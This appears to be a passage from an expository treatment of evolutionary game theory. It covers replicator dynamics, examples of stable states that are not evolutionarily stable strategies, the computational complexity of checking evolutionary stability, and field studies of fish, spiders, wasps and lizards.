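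Over a full cycle, each move still has an average share of one third. The logarithm of each share returns to its starting value, so each move's payoff must average zero over the cycle, which is possible only if the average shares are equal. A biologist who averaged several years of counts could therefore mistake a population that keeps cycling for one at equilibrium.

In the bad version, where a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds, the lead is negative and relative entropy rises. The population spirals outwards and comes to consist almost entirely of one move, then almost entirely of the next. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, call this the simplest example of an equilibrium that does not describe the outcome of the replicator dynamic.

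### An attracting mixture that fails every test

It is partly true that a population settles only at strategies that pass a test. Every Lyapunov stable state is a symmetric equilibrium strategy, because if some pure strategy earned more than the average at a state x, its share would grow exponentially in any population near x that contained it. The asymptotically stable states are exactly the ESSs when there are two pure strategies or the game is doubly symmetric, but with three pure strategies an asymptotically stable state need not be an ESS.

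Zeeman gave this example.

| Payoff to the row player | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| Strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| Strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

Every strategy earns 2/3 against the equal mixture, so the mixture is an equilibrium strategy and its evolutionary stability depends on the tie-break. The mixture earns (0 − 3 − 1)/3 = −4/3 against strategy 1, while strategy 1 earns 0 against itself. The mixture is therefore not even an NSS, so it fails all four tests.

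Let u and v be the amounts by which the shares of strategies 1 and 2 exceed one third. The mixture's lead over the population average is

8v² − 5u².

This is negative whenever u is large compared with v, however close the population is to the mixture. Relative entropy therefore rises in some directions from the mixture and falls in others. To see which effect prevails, we keep only the terms of the replicator dynamic that are proportional to u and v:

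rate of change of u = (17u + 22v)/9,
rate of change of v = −(19u + 23v)/9.

The eigenvalues of this system are (−1 ± i√2)/3. The negative real part makes the equal mixture asymptotically stable, and the imaginary part makes the population rotate around the mixture as it moves inwards. A full turn takes about 13 units of time, during which a small deviation shrinks to about 1 per cent of its original size.

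One can also check this without eigenvalues by measuring distance from the mixture with 19u² + 40uv + 22v². This quantity is positive everywhere except at the mixture, and in the simplified system it shrinks at a rate of two thirds of its current value per unit of time, in every direction. Its level curves are tilted ellipses, while those of relative entropy have a different shape, which is why relative entropy rises during part of each turn.

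In Zeeman's description, mutants playing strategy 1 have a slight advantage at first, but they help strategy 3 to spread, which removes the advantage. Strategy 2 then displaces strategy 3, and so on round the triangle. The ESS test compares the mixture with a population that has moved in one direction, and does not account for where the population goes next.

The game also has an ESS, strategy 1, which earns 0 against itself, while strategies 2 and 3 earn −3 and −1 against it. A population can therefore settle at strategy 1 or at the mixture, depending on where it starts. This could not happen if the mixture were an ESS, because an interior ESS is a GESS and attracts every interior state.

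A mixture can even attract every interior state without passing any test. In one of Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund's examples, three strategies beat each other in a cycle, as in rock–paper–scissors. Draws and losses have a payoff of zero, and the three wins may have different payoffs. The interior equilibrium always attracts every interior state, but it is an ESS only if the square roots of the three winning payoffs could be the side lengths of a triangle.

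Suppose Scissors earns 9 for beating Paper, and the other two wins earn 1 each. The square roots of these payoffs are 3, 1 and 1, which cannot be the side lengths of a triangle. The equilibrium strategy plays Rock and Scissors 9/19 of the time each and Paper 1/19. A mutant that never plays Rock, and plays Paper 29 per cent of the time, earns 1.85 against itself, while the equilibrium strategy earns 1.57 against it.

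Such cases are not rare. *A system-centered probabilistic formalism linking multiple equilibria and biodiversity* (2026) studies replicator systems with randomly drawn interactions. As one parameter of the random draw increases, ESSs almost disappear, but dynamically stable states remain. So a biologist who finds no ESS in a large game has learned little about whether the population will settle.

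### Animals that play one strategy and animals that mix

Whether Zeeman's example counts against the ESS depends on whether animals can inherit a mixed strategy. In the calculation above, each animal plays a single pure strategy, and the mixture is stable as a balance among the three types. Suppose instead that every resident randomises equally over all three strategies, and that a share ε of mutants always plays strategy 1. The mutants earn as much as the residents against residents and 4/3 more against mutants, so their overall lead is 4ε/3. They take over however rare they are at first, so the mixture is not stable in a population of randomisers.

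Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem that Ross Cressman proved about populations with finitely many types, pure or mixed, whose shares follow the replicator dynamic. A strategy x is an ESS exactly when, for every such collection of types that could produce x as their average, the population's average strategy returns to x after any small enough disturbance.

Taylor and Jonker came close to this idea. They noticed that a deviant group of pure types could beat their non-ESS equilibrium only if it shared its gains, so that the proportions within the group stayed the same. They thought this would require concerted action. An animal that randomises achieves the same effect without cooperation, because all its offspring inherit the same probabilities.

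This is a strong argument for the ESS where mixed strategies are heritable. Where animals can inherit only pure strategies, the test is too strict, so a biologist needs the dynamic to find every stable state. With infinitely many pure strategies, the test can be too lenient. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Oechssler and Riedel showing that even a strict equilibrium may be unstable under the replicator dynamic, although every finite approximation of the game is stable.

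### Cycles as outcomes

A population may also approach a cycle instead of a single state. With three pure strategies and pairwise meetings, the replicator dynamic can produce families of closed curves, as in standard rock–paper–scissors, but no limit cycle, which is a closed curve that populations approach from both inside and outside. Taylor and Jonker thought they had found a limit cycle in a game with three strategies, but Zeeman's analysis corrected them.

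With four strategies, the replicator dynamics can have a limit cycle, and simulations also show chaotic motion. Chakraborty, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Oscillatory evolutionarily stable state and limit cycle in replicator dynamics*, define an "oscillatory ESS" for populations that cycle and prove that it is a stable limit cycle. The original four tests cannot identify such outcomes because each examines a single strategy.

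### How many populations reach an ESS

An ESS attracts nearby populations, but its basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which populations reach it, may be small. With two pure strategies, the invasion barrier gives the size of the basin. In the coordination game, populations reach one convention from two thirds of all starting states and the other from one third. With more strategies, one usually has to simulate the dynamic to find the size of the basin.

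Huttegger and Zollman did this for a game that Maynard Smith devised to explain honest signals between relatives. A sender is either needy or healthy and can send a signal, which lowers its own fitness. The receiver can then give up a resource that helps the sender. In the game's signalling ESS, only needy senders signal, and receivers give only in response to a signal. The loss of fitness keeps healthy senders from signalling.

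Populations can also reach states in which nobody signals and receivers either always give or never give. These states are not ESSs, because without a signal, receivers who would respond to one behave the same as receivers who would ignore it. When the interests of sender and receiver conflicted significantly, most simulated populations ended up at these states rather than at the signalling ESS.

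If signalling reduces fitness too little to keep healthy senders honest, there is another equilibrium in which some healthy senders signal and some receivers ignore signals. This equilibrium is mixed, so it is not an ESS, by Selten's theorem on games with roles. But Huttegger and Zollman found that it is Lyapunov stable, and its basin of attraction appeared significantly larger than that of the signalling ESS in comparable cases.

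They do not recommend replacing the ESS with the NSS. Some Lyapunov stable states are not NSSs. When all payoffs are equal, every strategy is an NSS, so passing the test predicts nothing about where the population goes.

### Other ways of switching

The replicator dynamic fits cases where strategies are inherited, or where people imitate someone doing better and switch with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. But people may instead work out which strategy is best, even if nobody around them uses it. Economists have studied several rules of this kind.

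| Process | What players switch to | Result in a stable game |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | The strategy that currently earns most | Every population converges to the set of equilibria |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | Strategies with above-average payoffs, in proportion to the excess | Every population converges to the set of equilibria |
| Logit | Any strategy, with a probability that rises exponentially with its payoff | Every population converges to one state, which is close to an equilibrium if choices are nearly exact |
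| Replicator | Strategies already in use, by copying or inheritance | In a strictly stable game, interior populations converge; otherwise they may cycle |

The proof for the best response dynamic is short. Let b be the best reply to the population y, and suppose that y moves straight towards b, so that its rate of change is z = b − y. The gain still available from switching is G = (b − y)·Ay. While b remains the best reply, G changes at the rate

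−G + z·Az.

In a stable game z·Az is never positive, so the rate of change of G is at most −G, and G shrinks to zero. When G is zero, nobody can gain by switching, so the population is at an equilibrium.

Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, proves that the best response dynamic reaches an interior ESS in finite time, whereas the replicator dynamic only approaches it. Hofbauer also shows that in symmetric zero-sum games such as standard rock–paper–scissors, the best response and Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics converge, while the replicator dynamic cycles. The equal mixture in rock–paper–scissors passes the same tests whichever dynamic the population follows, so a biologist cannot predict from the tests alone whether the population will converge or cycle.

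Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a sensible rule for switching strategies that does not always lead to equilibrium in a stable game. Players are more likely to switch to a strategy the further its payoff exceeds the average, as in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, but they rarely switch to a strategy if the one it beats is also doing well. Suppose that in Rock–Paper–Scissors, Scissors is the most common strategy, followed by Paper, and both Rock and Scissors earn more than average. Rock beats Scissors, so players avoid Rock and keep switching to Scissors. This takes the population further from equal shares, and from many starting states it ends up in a limit cycle.

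The rule is contrived, but it always moves the population in a direction positively correlated with payoffs, which means at an acute angle to the direction of payoffs. At a GNSS, the payoffs make at most a right angle with the direction of the equilibrium. The two angles can add up to more than a right angle, in which case the population moves away from the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sandholm rule this out with a further condition, integrability, which roughly means that how strongly players favour one strategy does not depend systematically on how well another is doing.

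Even a GESS may fail to attract all interior states under some imitation rules. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider rules in which a strategy's growth depends on an increasing function f of its payoff. A linear f gives the replicator dynamic. If f is not convex, meaning its slope falls somewhere as payoffs rise, there are games in which an interior ESS is not globally stable. For convex f, they could prove global stability only in games with three pure strategies, and in 2003 they left the general case open.

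The local prediction is more robust. Given mild technical conditions, a regular ESS is asymptotically stable under every smooth imitation rule in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster.

### Change in discrete steps

Many insects have one generation a year, and drivers choose a route once a day. For such populations, the replicator dynamic has a version with separate rounds:

new yᵢ = yᵢ[1 + α(Ay)ᵢ]/[1 + α y·Ay].

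The step size α measures how strongly one round of payoffs affects the next round's shares. In biology it is small if the contest has little effect on an animal's total number of offspring.

Taylor and Jonker used a form of rock–paper–scissors to show why α matters. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw −ε. Against any population y, the equal mixture x scores ε|x − y|² more than y's own average, so x is a GESS, and in continuous time the population spirals in to it. If ε is small, the spiral is almost a circle. A population that changes in steps moves roughly along a tangent to that circle, which carries it outward. If the steps are too long, this outward error exceeds the inward pull.

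Linearising the rule at the equal mixture shows that small deviations die out if

α < 2ε/(1 + ε²).

For ε = 0.1, α must be below 0.198. The right-hand side never exceeds 1, so with α = 1, as in Taylor and Jonker's model, the mixture fails this condition for every ε.

A population that starts near a regular ESS converges to it under any small enough constant step size, because the continuous system's eigenvalues there have negative real parts. For ESSs in general, Avramopoulos proves in *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* that populations starting nearby converge if a suitable rule sets the step size each round. He gives such a rule, but could not show that a constant step size is enough for an interior ESS to attract all interior states. Badly chosen step sizes can make the population's movement chaotic.

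Whether a population converges can depend on the form of the rule as well as the step size. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2024) compares three discrete models that all become the replicator dynamic as the steps shrink. It uses congestion games with two choices, in which a choice becomes less attractive as more players make it. A model of competition within a species converges for every parameter value. With large steps, a model of imitation can converge, fail to converge or become chaotic. The third model, which multiplies each choice's share by an exponential function of its payoff, almost always becomes chaotic as the step size grows.

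Hawk–Dove shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there is a small gap between the Hawk share and one half. Under the separate-rounds rule above, each round multiplies the gap by 2/(2 + α), which is always between 0 and 1. Under the exponential rule, each round multiplies it by 1 − α/2. The population then overshoots one half in every round if α is above 2, and each overshoot is larger than the last if α is above 4, even though half Hawk passes all four tests whatever the value of α.

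### Finite populations and mutation

In a finite population, chance can override selection. If every animal is a pure Hawk or a pure Dove and there is no mutation, one type eventually disappears, even though selection pushes the share of each towards one half, but this may take an extremely long time. The useful questions are therefore how long a state lasts and how likely a mutant is to replace the residents.

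For this reason, biologists use a modified test for a population of N animals. Let two residents earn a each when they meet and two mutants d, and let a resident earn b against a mutant and the mutant c against the resident. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (2025) gives the conditions for the case in which payoffs have only a weak effect on reproduction:

1. (N − 2)a + b > (N − 1)c
2. 2(N − 2)a + (N + 1)b > (2N − 1)c + (N − 2)d

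The first condition means that a single mutant earns less than the residents. The second means that the mutant is less likely to take over than a neutral mutant. In a very large population, the second condition requires the resident's invasion barrier to be above one third.

In the coordination game with a = 1, d = 2 and b = c = 0, the worse convention is an ESS with a barrier of exactly one third. Both sides of the second condition equal 2(N − 2), so the convention fails it in a population of any size. A mutant playing the better convention is as likely to take over as a neutral mutant, even though the worse convention is an ESS.

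These conditions assume a well-mixed population, in which any two animals are equally likely to meet. *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2026) extends the modified test to animals that meet only their neighbours on a network. If each animal has few neighbours, mutants may jointly invade a convention that would be stable in a well-mixed population. In a version of rock–paper–scissors where one strategy earns more against itself than the other two do, network structure may also allow that strategy to dominate.

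What theorists need to calculate depends on the mutation rate. If mutations are very rare, one type has usually taken over before the next mutant arrives. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) explains that evolution can then be described by each mutant's chance of taking over. If mutations are frequent, several types coexist, and theorists use an equation that combines selection with mutation, such as the replicator–mutator dynamic in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives* (2025).

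Even slow mutation can turn a cycle into convergence. Suppose that players of standard rock–paper–scissors abandon their strategy at a rate μ and pick one of the three moves at random. Selection leaves the relative entropy of the equal mixture unchanged, as before, but mutation now reduces it at the rate

μ[(1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + 1/y₃)/9 − 1].

This is positive unless the three shares are equal, so every interior population converges to equal shares for any positive μ. In the bad version with payoffs of 1 and −2, the equal mixture attracts nearby populations if μ is above 1/6, although it fails all four tests.

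Payoffs can also vary from one generation to the next, with the weather or the food supply. Kroumi (2026), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Stability under Random Payoffs*, shows that in an infinite population with such variation, average payoffs are not enough to determine whether a resident resists invasion. A mutant ties with the resident only if the two have equal fitness against the resident in practically every generation. If the usual tie-break is also inconclusive, the size of the fluctuations helps to determine whether the mutant dies out, spreads or remains exactly neutral.

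## How hard it is to check each test

In a game with two pure strategies, comparing four payoffs is enough to check whether a strategy passes any of the four tests. In larger games there are infinitely many mutants to consider, and the check ranges from a short calculation to one too long for any computer to finish in practice.

### P, NP and coNP

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n³ for a game with n strategies. A method that checks every subset of the strategies is not fast, because each extra strategy doubles the number of subsets. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a fast method can answer. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a fast method can check, and coNP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof.

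Whether a group of 100 people includes ten who all know each other is an example of a question in NP, because a list of the ten would prove that the answer is yes. Finding the list may be much harder, because there are about 17 trillion groups of ten. If both numbers can vary, the question is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. If they are right, there is no fast method for coNP-complete questions either, because any method that answers a question also answers its opposite.

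Deciding whether a strategy passes any given one of the four tests is in coNP, because a single successful mutant proves that it fails. *A Note on the Computational Hardness of Evolutionary Stable Strategies* (Nisan, 2006) shows that this proof is short for the ESS test. If the payoffs are fractions and a successful mutant exists, then at least one successful mutant has probabilities that are fractions of moderate length.

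### When definiteness is enough

An interior equilibrium strategy x earns −z·Az more than the population average, where z is the change in shares from x to the population. So x is an ESS and a GESS if A is negative definite on changes whose entries sum to zero, meaning that z·Az is negative for every such nonzero z. It is an NSS and a GNSS if A is negative semidefinite on these changes, meaning that z·Az is never positive.

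A computer can check this without trying any mutants. *The Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Etessami and Lochbihler, 2008) applies a classical determinant criterion to a matrix with one row and column fewer than A, such as the matrix B described earlier. B is positive definite exactly when all the square blocks in its top left corner have positive determinants. In rock–paper–scissors with w for a win and −l for a loss, B is w − l times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The determinants are 2(w − l) and 3(w − l)², and both are positive only if w exceeds l. For a game with 100 strategies, the check takes fewer than 200,000 multiplications by a standard method.

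The same calculation decides the local tests for a regular equilibrium x, where every unused strategy does strictly worse against x. Any mutant that does as well against x as x itself then uses only strategies that x uses, so we can delete the unused rows and columns first.

John Haigh claimed in 1975 that definiteness works for every ESS, provided one keeps all the best replies to x. Andris Abakuks found an error in 1980. If two or more best replies are unused, an ESS can fail the definiteness check. An example is Abstain in the earlier game with an invitation to play a coordination game. It is a GESS, and its lead can be written as

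y₂² + y₃² + 4y₂y₃,

where y₂ and y₃ are the shares that follow the two conventions. This would be negative if y₂ were 1 and y₃ were −1, so the definiteness check fails. But shares of a population cannot be negative, so no mutant corresponds to those numbers.

### Copositivity

The global tests therefore need a condition that covers only non-negative numbers. Since the entries of y sum to one, multiplying x·Ay by that sum changes nothing:

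x·Ay − y·Ay = (1·y)(x·Ay) − y·Ay = y·(1xᵀA − A)y.

Here 1 is a column of ones, so every row of 1xᵀA lists what x earns against each pure strategy. Entry (i, j) of the matrix M = 1xᵀA − A is what x earns against j minus what i earns against j.

The strategy x is a GNSS exactly when y·My ≥ 0 for every strategy y. Multiplying y by a positive number does not change the sign of y·My, so the condition is the same without the requirement that the entries of y sum to one. It then says that v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v without negative entries, and a matrix M with this property is called copositive. The value of y·My is always zero at y = x. If M is copositive and y·My is not zero for any other strategy y, x is a GESS.

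For half Hawk, M has rows (½, −½) and (−½, ½), and

v·Mv = ½(v₁ − v₂)².

This is never negative, and among strategies it is zero only at half Hawk.

Etessami and Lochbihler, following earlier work by Immanuel Bomze, derive a similar criterion for the local tests. An equilibrium strategy x is an ESS exactly when z·Az is negative for every nonzero change z whose entries sum to zero, that involves only best replies to x, and that does not reduce the share of an unused strategy. For an NSS, z·Az may also be zero.

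Ruling out negative entries in v makes the check harder. Without that restriction, one can rotate the axes until v·Mv is a sum of squares with coefficients, and the signs of the coefficients determine the result. But the rotation mixes the entries of v, so the new coordinates no longer show which vectors are non-negative. The lowest value may lie on any face of the strategy space, and there is one face for every nonempty set of pure strategies. Finding the candidate on a single face requires only linear equations, but there are 2ⁿ − 1 faces, which is 31 for five strategies and about a billion for thirty.

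As a shortcut, we can check whether M is positive semidefinite or becomes so when we lower some of its entries. Any such M is copositive. Abstain passes this check, but with five or more strategies some copositive matrices fail it.

### Nisan's game on a triangle

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines joining some pairs of them. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, like the ten people who all know each other. Nisan turns the search for a clique into a stability test. Each vertex is a pure strategy that earns 1 against its neighbours, ½ against itself and 0 against every other vertex. An additional strategy, numbered 0, earns

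a = 1 − 1/(2k)

against everything, and every strategy earns a against it. The number k is the clique size in question.

In a triangle, all three vertices are neighbours, so the largest clique has size 3.

| Payoff to the row player | against 0 | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 0 | a | a | a | a |
| Vertex 1 | a | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Vertex 2 | a | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Vertex 3 | a | 1 | 1 | ½ |

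Let the vertices have shares y₁, y₂ and y₃, with total s. Strategy 0's lead over the population average is

½(y₁² + y₂² + y₃² − s²/k).

For a given s, the sum of squares is lowest, at s²/3, when the three shares are equal. The lead is therefore at least ½s²(1/3 − 1/k), and it is smallest against the mutant with equal shares. The table below gives the lead when nobody else plays strategy 0.

| k | a | Lead over one vertex | Lead over an equal mix of two | Lead over an equal mix of three | Strategy 0 |
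|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/24 | GESS |
| 3 | 5/6 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 0 | GNSS, not an ESS |
| 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/12 | not even an NSS |

At k = 2, strategy 0 beats every single vertex and never loses to a mixture of two. Only a mutant that uses all three vertices beats strategy 0, and it does so however rare it is, because strategy 0's lead is −s²/12 for every s. In a large graph, the only successful mutants may be mixtures of dozens of strategies.

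These results agree with Nisan's theorem that strategy 0 is an ESS exactly when the graph has no clique of size k. Nisan assumes that k is strictly between 1 and the number of vertices, so for a triangle the theorem covers only k = 2. But his proofs about strategy 0 also work for k = 3 and k = 4.

For other graphs, Nisan adapts a 1965 result by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus. If a mixture uses two vertices that are not neighbours, moving the probability of both onto whichever does better against the rest of the mixture raises the mixture's payoff against itself. The best mixture therefore uses only a clique, and it plays the members of a largest clique equally often. If that clique has size c, the mixture earns 1 − 1/(2c). So strategy 0 is a GESS if k is greater than c, only a GNSS if they are equal, and unstable if k is smaller, as Avramopoulos and Ghost of Helags also observe.

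A fast way to recognise an ESS could therefore be used to quickly determine whether a graph has a clique of a given size. So recognising an ESS is coNP-complete. Nisan proves this, and Etessami and Lochbihler's construction with cliques also implies it. Strategy 0 is an equalizer, so its local and global results coincide and the same game shows that all four tests are hard. Avramopoulos states the result for the GESS in *On incremental deployability* and notes that it holds even for a symmetric payoff matrix, as in Nisan's game.

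Avramopoulos and Ghost of Helags announced a fast method for finding the largest clique, which would prove that P equals NP and make all these checks fast. Computer scientists still treat whether P equals NP as an open question.

### Hard global tests for easy local ones

A small change to Nisan's game separates the local tests from the global ones. Raise the payoff of strategy 0 against itself by a small amount d. Every mutant now earns strictly less against strategy 0 than strategy 0 earns against itself, so it is an ESS whatever the graph looks like. If V is the average payoff the vertex players would earn among themselves, the lead of strategy 0 becomes

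s²(a − V) + ds(1 − s).

When everyone plays a vertex, s is 1 and the second term vanishes. So strategy 0 is a GNSS only if a ≥ V for every mixture of vertices, and we again need to know the size of the largest clique. On the triangle with k = 2, strategy 0 would now be an ESS but not a GNSS.

| Equilibrium strategy | Local tests (ESS, NSS) | Global tests (GESS, GNSS) |
|---|---|---|
| Interior | fast | fast |
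| Not interior, every unused strategy strictly worse | fast | coNP-complete |
| Not interior, some unused strategies tie | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

Ties with unused strategies are rare when payoffs are arbitrary numbers. Etessami and Lochbihler cite a theorem by John Harsanyi that almost all games have only regular equilibria. Recognising an ESS is therefore hard mainly in games with built-in ties, such as repeated games, while the global tests are hard with or without ties.

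### Deciding whether a game has an ESS

Deciding whether a game has any ESS is harder still. Etessami and Lochbihler proved that this problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP and every problem in coNP. In one of their constructions, each ESS corresponds to a way of satisfying a list of logical conditions. These ESSs are all regular, so each is easy to recognise once found, but finding one is as hard as satisfying the conditions. Deciding whether a game has a regular ESS is NP-complete.

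Nisan's game gives a slightly stronger result for ESSs in general. If the largest clique is smaller than k, strategy 0 is an ESS. If it is larger than k, the equal mixture of its members is an ESS. The game has no ESS exactly when the largest clique has size k, for example when the graph is a triangle and k = 3.

In *The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, first presented at a conference in 2013, Conitzer (2018) proved that deciding whether a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ. Problems in this class are about whether some first choice works against every second choice. Here the first choice is the resident strategy and the second is the mutant. No fast method is known for such problems, even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

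Conitzer's proof adds copies of certain strategies to a game, because a strategy with an exact copy cannot be part of an ESS. He concedes that this is "a bit of a cheat", since one could merge the copies. But he also proves the result for games in which every pure strategy is the only best reply to some mixture, so there are no copies to merge. According to *Existence of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies Remains Hard to Decide* (2017), deciding whether a game has an ESS also stays hard for a wide range of payoff values. Blanc and Hansen study games with more than two players, for which the problem is even harder.

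### Algorithms

Programs can still solve many games of moderate size. The usual method for two-player games goes through the possible supports, looks for an equilibrium strategy with each support and tests it for stability. It needs to test only one equilibrium per support, because if two equilibria have the same support, neither is an ESS.

With three or more players, an ESS can share its support with another equilibrium strategy, so the algorithm in Ganzfried's *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (2025) keeps searching each support after finding the first equilibrium. On a laptop, the program took an average of 15 seconds to search a random three-player game with eight pure strategies, and under a second to find a first ESS if there was one. From three to eight strategies, each additional strategy multiplied the average search time by 2.4 to 4.6. If each further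 strategy tripled the time, a game with 20 strategies would take about three months.

The program looks first for pure mutants that can invade, then for mixed ones. In 100 random games with eight strategies, it found 1,482 equilibria, of which 258 were ESSs. A pure mutant could invade 1,167 of the other 1,224, or 95 per cent. So cases like the triangle at k = 2, where no pure mutant can invade but a mixed one can, seem to be uncommon in random games.

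*Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes a second program, which handles two-player games with several moves and private information. It works with sequences of moves instead of listing every complete plan of action. For each equilibrium strategy x, the program searches the mutants y that do as well against x as x does itself, and finds the one that minimises x·Ay − y·Ay. In a model of cancer, cells receive an unreliable signal about the strength of a therapy and then grow, become resistant or lie dormant. For this model, the program found seven equilibria in 0.29 seconds, three of them ESSs. In the largest random games, the median time was 21 seconds but the average was 165, because a few games took far longer.

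Both programs treat payoff differences below 0.00001 as ties and ignore mutants within a distance of 0.01 from the resident, so they are least reliable where the strict and weak tests differ. Another approach is to test copositivity directly. *A Finite-Termination Algorithm for Testing Copositivity over the Semidefinite Cone* (2026) does this for a related problem, in which v represents a positive semidefinite matrix, alone or combined with non-negative numbers. The algorithm always stops after finitely many steps with either a proof of copositivity or a vector that disproves it, but the number of steps can be very large.

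Some applications assume that an ESS exists. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2026) models a physician who chooses a treatment expecting the cancer cells to settle at an ESS, and it assumes that there is one under every treatment. This is a strong assumption, since the 2025 program found an ESS in only 11 of the 25 largest random games with private information.

### Whether populations can find these strategies

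Nisan regards the hardness of recognising an ESS as "somewhat critical of the whole notion". Conitzer finds this hardness ironic, because theorists often use the ESS to explain how a simple process could reach an equilibrium, yet an ESS is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Avramopoulos concludes in *On the computational complexity of evolution* that, unless P equals NP, these results cast doubt on the ESS as a general foundation for theories of evolution.

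A population can stay at an ESS without recognising it, because mutants that earn less leave fewer offspring. Theorists still face the difficulty of recognising one, and switching from payoff tests to dynamics does not remove it. Avramopoulos proves that recognising an asymptotically stable state of the replicator dynamic is also coNP-complete, even when both players always receive the same payoff. *Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* points out that eigenvalues cannot settle every case unless P equals NP, because a computer can calculate them quickly.

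The results on finding an ESS are a more serious objection. Etessami and Lochbihler prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can come close to an ESS in every game that has one, where "close" means within 1/m of the correct probability for each of the m pure strategies. If populations always came this close within a number of generations that grew only as a fixed power of m, simulating them on a computer would be such a method. So if P does not equal NP, there must be games with an ESS in which populations settle elsewhere, never settle or take an extremely long time.

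A GESS is easier to find than to verify, and a population can settle at one even when there is no practical way to prove that it is a GESS. Every interior population converges to a GESS under the replicator dynamic, and Avramopoulos proves that a related rule with discrete steps also converges to it if the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm that finds an approximate equilibrium in any game with a GNSS. If the game has a GESS, the GESS is the only symmetric equilibrium strategy, so the algorithm's output approaches it as the required accuracy increases.

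Conitzer argues that hardness results concern the worst cases, and that games in practice may have a structure that makes them easy. The argument is convincing for most models of animal contests. Maynard Smith and Price's table has five strategies and therefore only 31 supports. Waiting contests are strictly stable however many waiting times they allow, so there is no need to search for mutants that could invade their equilibrium. A computer can also find an equalizer quickly by linear programming.

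The reply is weaker for repeated games. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who remembers only the previous round needs an opening move and a response to each of four possible outcomes. There are 32 such pure strategies, and therefore more than four billion possible supports. Payoff ties are also common in repeated games, so the fast check for regular equilibria often does not apply.

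## What animals and laboratory groups show

A theorist who knows the payoffs can work out which tests a strategy passes, but field biologists have to estimate the payoffs from the population they are watching. They learn little from a population that stays the same, because a strategy that passes any of the four tests can persist, and so can one that fails them all if no mutant able to invade has appeared. They learn more from how a population responds to a disturbance.

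| After a disturbance, the population | This suggests |
|---|---|
| returns, if the disturbance was small | an ESS |
| returns from any mix that still contains the resident's pure strategies | a GESS |
| drifts, or cycles without coming closer or moving away | only an NSS or a GNSS |
| moves further away | none of the four |

None of these observations is conclusive. Zeeman's mixture attracts nearby populations although it meets none of the three stability definitions, and a population that changes in large steps can overshoot a GESS. An ideal study would therefore fix the payoffs, disturb the population and follow it for a long time, which is rarely possible with wild animals.

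### Fighting fish, spiders and wasps

The model of waiting contests predicts that contests vary greatly in length and that neither animal shows how long it intends to stay. Maynard Smith compared both predictions with Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. The fish's contests varied greatly in length, and Simpson found no consistent difference between the behaviour of the eventual winner and loser until close to the end. Maynard Smith thought these results agreed rather well with the model, but admitted that it could not explain why the fish use so many different displays.

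The agreement on length is weak evidence, because many other theories also predict variable contests. Badly matched fish, for example, might settle quickly and evenly matched ones slowly. The model also makes a more specific prediction, which Maynard Smith did not check. If each fish gives up at the same constant rate, contests end at twice that rate. About 37 per cent of contests should then last longer than the average, and about 14 per cent should last more than twice the average.

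Even a perfect match would show only that the fish play the equilibrium strategy. To test whether that strategy is globally stable, an experimenter would have to start with fish that wait far too long, let them breed, and see whether their descendants return to the predicted mix.

Researchers have experimented on funnel-web spiders, which fight over webs. Early in a fight the spiders vibrate the web, which reveals any difference in weight, and the lighter spider then retreats. Maynard Smith reports that gluing a small lead weight to the back of a likely loser can turn it into the winner. The lead presumably doesn't make the spider a better fighter, so the result is good evidence that the spiders use weight as a cue to settle fights. But the experiment doesn't test whether this strategy is stable, because it changes one spider's apparent weight without changing the population's strategy. A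 test of stability would require spiders that ignore weight and a count of their offspring.

Other field studies test whether the behaviours in a mixture are equally successful. Female dung flies prefer fresh cowpats, so a male can wait at a fresh pat with many rivals or an older one with few. Geoff Parker found that males spread themselves over the pats as would equalise their success. Female digger wasps can dig a burrow or enter an existing one and risk fighting its owner. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, report that a model with a mixed ESS explained the data from one population of these wasps, but a second population was apparently not at an ESS.

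The model's fit to the first population is more impressive because the second shows that the model can fail. However, equal success is only the Nash condition for a mixture. Every mixed strategy that passes any of the four tests satisfies this condition, but so do many that pass none.

### Three kinds of male lizard

From 1990 to 1995, Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively studied side-blotched lizards in California, including how the mix of male types on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop changed over time. *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces their 1996 article. Males have orange, blue or yellow throats. Orange males are very aggressive, hold large territories and take females from blue males. Blue males guard small territories well enough to keep yellow males out. Yellow males hold no territory and sneak matings, mostly with females that orange males are not watching.

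Each type therefore does well against one of the others and badly against the third, as in rock–paper–scissors. The types were common in the order this suggests: blue males in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again in 1995.

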